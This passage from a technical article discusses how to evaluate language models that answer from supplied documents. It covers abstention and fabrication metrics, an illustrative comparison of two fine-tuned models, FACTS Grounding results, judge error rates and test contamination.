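| Support | Share of claims that follow from the supplied documents | Whether the answer is useful, and whether the documents are true |
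| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose passage supports the claim beside it | Claims with no citation, and pages added to an answer written from memory |
| Correct abstention | Share of questions the model can't answer from the documents or from memory where it says that the information is missing | Refusals elsewhere: a model that refuses everything scores 100% |
| Wrongful refusal | Share of questions the documents do answer where the model declines | Fabrication: a model that never refuses scores a perfect 0% |

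A vague answer can pass a test that only checks whether the documents support it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of benchmarks from Google, gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply that the company "faced challenges" is fully supported by the supplied report but useless to the user. The judges therefore also check whether a reply addresses the request, and they count an evasive reply as inaccurate.

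Abstention also needs a careful definition. When Thakur and colleagues also counted as abstentions any replies that denied an item existed, their conclusions about retrieval held, but those about model release dates and step-by-step thinking changed. Their questions included a short story about what the player was doing. Removing the story raised correct abstention for all ten models they tried it on, so a bare question may make a model look more cautious than it is. Test questions should read like the messages nurses send.

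The precision and recall of Finlayson and colleagues combine some of these measures, but neither shows whether a correct answer came from the passage.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a developer tests two fine-tuned models on 100 questions that the original model could answer and 100 that it couldn't. Each question is asked under all five conditions, which makes 1,000 prompts per model. With an altered page, the correct answer is the one on the page. With distractors only or no documents, the fine-tuned model should answer the questions that the original model could answer and abstain on the others. These invented counts show how many responses were correct.

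| Documents in the prompt | Model A, known | Model A, unknown | Model B, known | Model B, unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting page | 96 | 50 | 96 | 92 |
| Supporting page and distractors | 95 | 45 | 94 | 88 |
| Distractors only | 93 | 90 | 70 | 5 |
| None | 94 | 92 | 85 | 5 |
| Altered page | 10 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 388 | 327 | 435 | 280 |

Both models answer correctly 715 times, or 71.5%. They also both score 96 on familiar questions with a supporting page, which is roughly what many public reading tests measure.

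Model A largely ignores its documents. When an altered page contradicts an answer the model has learned, it follows the page only 10 times in 100. When it hasn't learned the answer, it uses the supporting page only half the time. If most of its other replies in that cell are refusals, its errors may look like caution, but the nurse still doesn't get an answer that was in the prompt.

Model B reads documents well but makes up answers when retrieval fails. When the prompt contains only distractors, it abstains on just 5 of the 100 unfamiliar questions. The developer should read the other 95 replies and trace each figure to its source. If the figure is on a distractor page, the model needs training in checking which pump a page describes. If it appears nowhere in the prompt, the model is guessing. In both cases, the training data needs more prompts that lack the evidence, paired with answers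 that identify the missing information.

The tie also depends on giving every condition equal weight. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 questions about unfamiliar equipment, and the search finds the right page, along with some distractors, for 900 of them. At the rates in the table, Model A would respond correctly to 495 and Model B to 797. But Model B would fabricate about 95 answers after failed searches, compared with at most 10 from Model A. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the developer should report the cells separately before combining them.

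With 100 questions in a cell, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The counts above are far enough apart that this doesn't matter, but a difference of three or four points in one cell would mean little.

### Closed-book fabrication before and after training

The grid can show that a model fabricates, but not whether fine-tuning caused it. Finding the cause requires the comparison proposed in the previous section, between two copies of the model trained on the same expert answers, one with documents and one without. Both copies need the same training settings, with the loss calculated only on the answers. The same closed-book tests measure forgetting and fabrication in the original model and both copies. For the fabrication test, the questions can be about equipment released after the training data's cutoff date.

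Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because a refusal and an invented answer count equally as failures. On Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and o4-mini 20.4%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and o4-mini only 10.5%, so GPT-5 mini answered about 16% of the questions incorrectly and o4-mini about 69%.

Let $f_0$ be the share of the unknowable questions that the original model answers with a definite claim, and let $f_{\text{closed}}$ and $f_{\text{grounded}}$ be the shares for the copies trained without and with documents. If training without documents increases fabrication, the fraction of that increase that the documents prevent is

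$$\frac{f_{\text{closed}} - f_{\text{grounded}}}{f_{\text{closed}} - f_0}$$

Suppose the original model fabricates answers to 20% of the questions, the copy trained without documents to 60%, and the copy trained with documents to 30%. Fabrication rose by 40 percentage points without documents and by 10 with them, so the documents prevented three quarters of the increase. A negative fraction would mean that the copy trained with documents fabricated more often than the copy trained without them.

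A pretrained model that has never learned to answer questions is a poor baseline because it may fail just by getting the format wrong. Adding a copy trained only on facts the model already knew, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would separate the effect of learning to answer questions from the effect of unfamiliar content.

Nobody appears to have published the full comparison. Kaplan and colleagues and Becker and colleagues measured the harm from unfamiliar answers but didn't train a copy of the model with documents. Lee and colleagues trained on the same answers with and without passages, but in tests without passages they measured only accuracy, not how often the models made up answers to questions none of them could know.

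Finlayson and colleagues came closest to testing whether the trained model answers from its documents, but they found the opposite of the desired effect. They trained Llama 3 on the same kind of reference answers with and without passages, then tested it with no passages in the prompt.

| Version | Attempted answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Before further training | 30.3% |
| Trained on answers without passages | 44.9% |
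| Trained on answers with passages | 55.5% |

Training with passages raised the error rate by 25.2 points, while training without them raised it by 14.6. But when the test prompt included two passages, the model trained with passages got 78.9% of its attempted answers right, compared with 71.8% for the model trained without them.

This comparison doesn't fairly test carefully grounded demonstrations, because many of the passages may not have supported the answers, and such examples might have taught the model to answer regardless of the evidence. Prompts without passages may also have disrupted the model that was trained with passages. The figures also exclude refusals, so they don't show how often each version fabricated answers across all the questions. Even so, the result is a reason to run the test before assuming that documents in the prompt have protected a model against fabrication.

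### Where current models stand

The best-known public test of long answers from supplied documents is FACTS Grounding. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first version with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as medicine, law and finance. A survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%.

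The second version kept the same prompts but changed the judges. A response counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and every claim that needs support has it. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models in late 2025. The next table compares some of those scores with the same models' scores on closed-book questions.

| Model | Answers from documents | Closed-book answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
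| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Models that recalled more facts didn't reliably stay closer to the documents. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions but about five points worse with documents. GPT-5 mini did far worse than o3 on closed-book questions but scored 22 points higher than o3 with documents.

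In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on FACTS Grounding, with 76.17%. That ranking predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is out of date. The October 2026 Vectara leaderboard is more recent, but it covers only summaries, and its scores can't be compared with those from FACTS Grounding.

FACTS Grounding uses requests chosen to be answerable from the document, so it doesn't measure what a model does after a failed search. It also has no altered documents and no matching closed-book condition, so a model can get credit for a claim it remembered, as long as the claim is also in the document.

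### How judge errors change the scores

Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human raters on 320 responses. The human raters marked 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report. The last three rows show the judges from the first version of the benchmark.

| Judge | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
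| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 22 of 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 249 of 252 | 58 of 68 |
| GPT-4o | 223 of 252 | 48 of 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 198 of 252 | 49 of 68 |

The two current judges agreed with people on 75.9% and 71.6% of the responses. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with them on 78.8%, but would have caught no ungrounded responses. The older judges passed at least 70% of the ungrounded responses, so stricter judging probably explains much of the drop in the top score from 83.6% to the seventies.

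Suppose that a judge passes a share $a$ of grounded responses and a share $b$ of ungrounded ones. If a share $g$ of a model's responses are really grounded, its expected score is

$$s = ag + b(1 - g) = b + (a - b)g$$

Averaged over the two current judges, $a$ is about 0.78 and $b$ about 0.42. A perfectly grounded model would score 78%, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as only 3.6 points. GPT-5.2's score of 76.17% would therefore be close to the highest possible.

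However, the correction isn't reliable for individual models. At the same error rates, even a model with no grounded responses would score 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2%. The rule against evasive answers may account for some of this gap, but the judges probably also make different errors on different models' writing. A developer comparing two models should therefore have people label a sample from each one, in every cell of the grid.

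Judges do better on simpler decisions. Thakur and colleagues had three people label 70 responses as abstentions, denials that the item exists, or attempted answers, and their judge matched the majority label on 96%. Grading an answer's correctness was harder, even for people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' average agreement with people was 0.66 and people's agreement with each other was 0.42, though on only 30 answers.

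For much of the grid, a developer can avoid model judges by asking for one fact at a time. A program can check whether the reply gives three seconds, six seconds or neither, and people can read the few replies it can't classify. Judges are necessary only for longer answers, where every claim needs checking. Using judges from more than one developer, as Cheng and colleagues did, helps offset models' tendency to favour their own output.

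### Questions the model has already seen

Memorised test questions weaken the grid because they make a model seem better at reading passages than it is. For most models, only the developer can search the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) avoids this problem by using nanochat, a small model with public pretraining data. The researchers can check whether the answer to each question was in that data, then compare the model's accuracy without a passage, with a supporting passage and with distractors.

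With other models, the safest questions concern facts that appeared after training ended. Published cut-off dates can be wrong, so Thakur and colleagues also test each model without retrieval on questions it should be unable to answer from memory. A model that often answers correctly has probably seen the answers. Cheng and colleagues note that when many models have different cut-off dates, it is hard to guarantee that none has seen the answers. For their search benchmark they chose obscure subjects and questions that take several steps, which makes memorised answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

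Keeping test prompts secret prevents developers from training on them. FACTS publishes only some of its prompts, and Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, runs the models on the rest. But the documents came from the web, so a model may already have learned what is in them.

A hospital can better test whether the model is reading the documents or remembering answers by using its own unpublished procedures, or altered pages written after training. It should also split the data by manual instead of by question. If one question about E-47 is in the training set and a reworded version is in the test set, a model can pass by remembering the answer.
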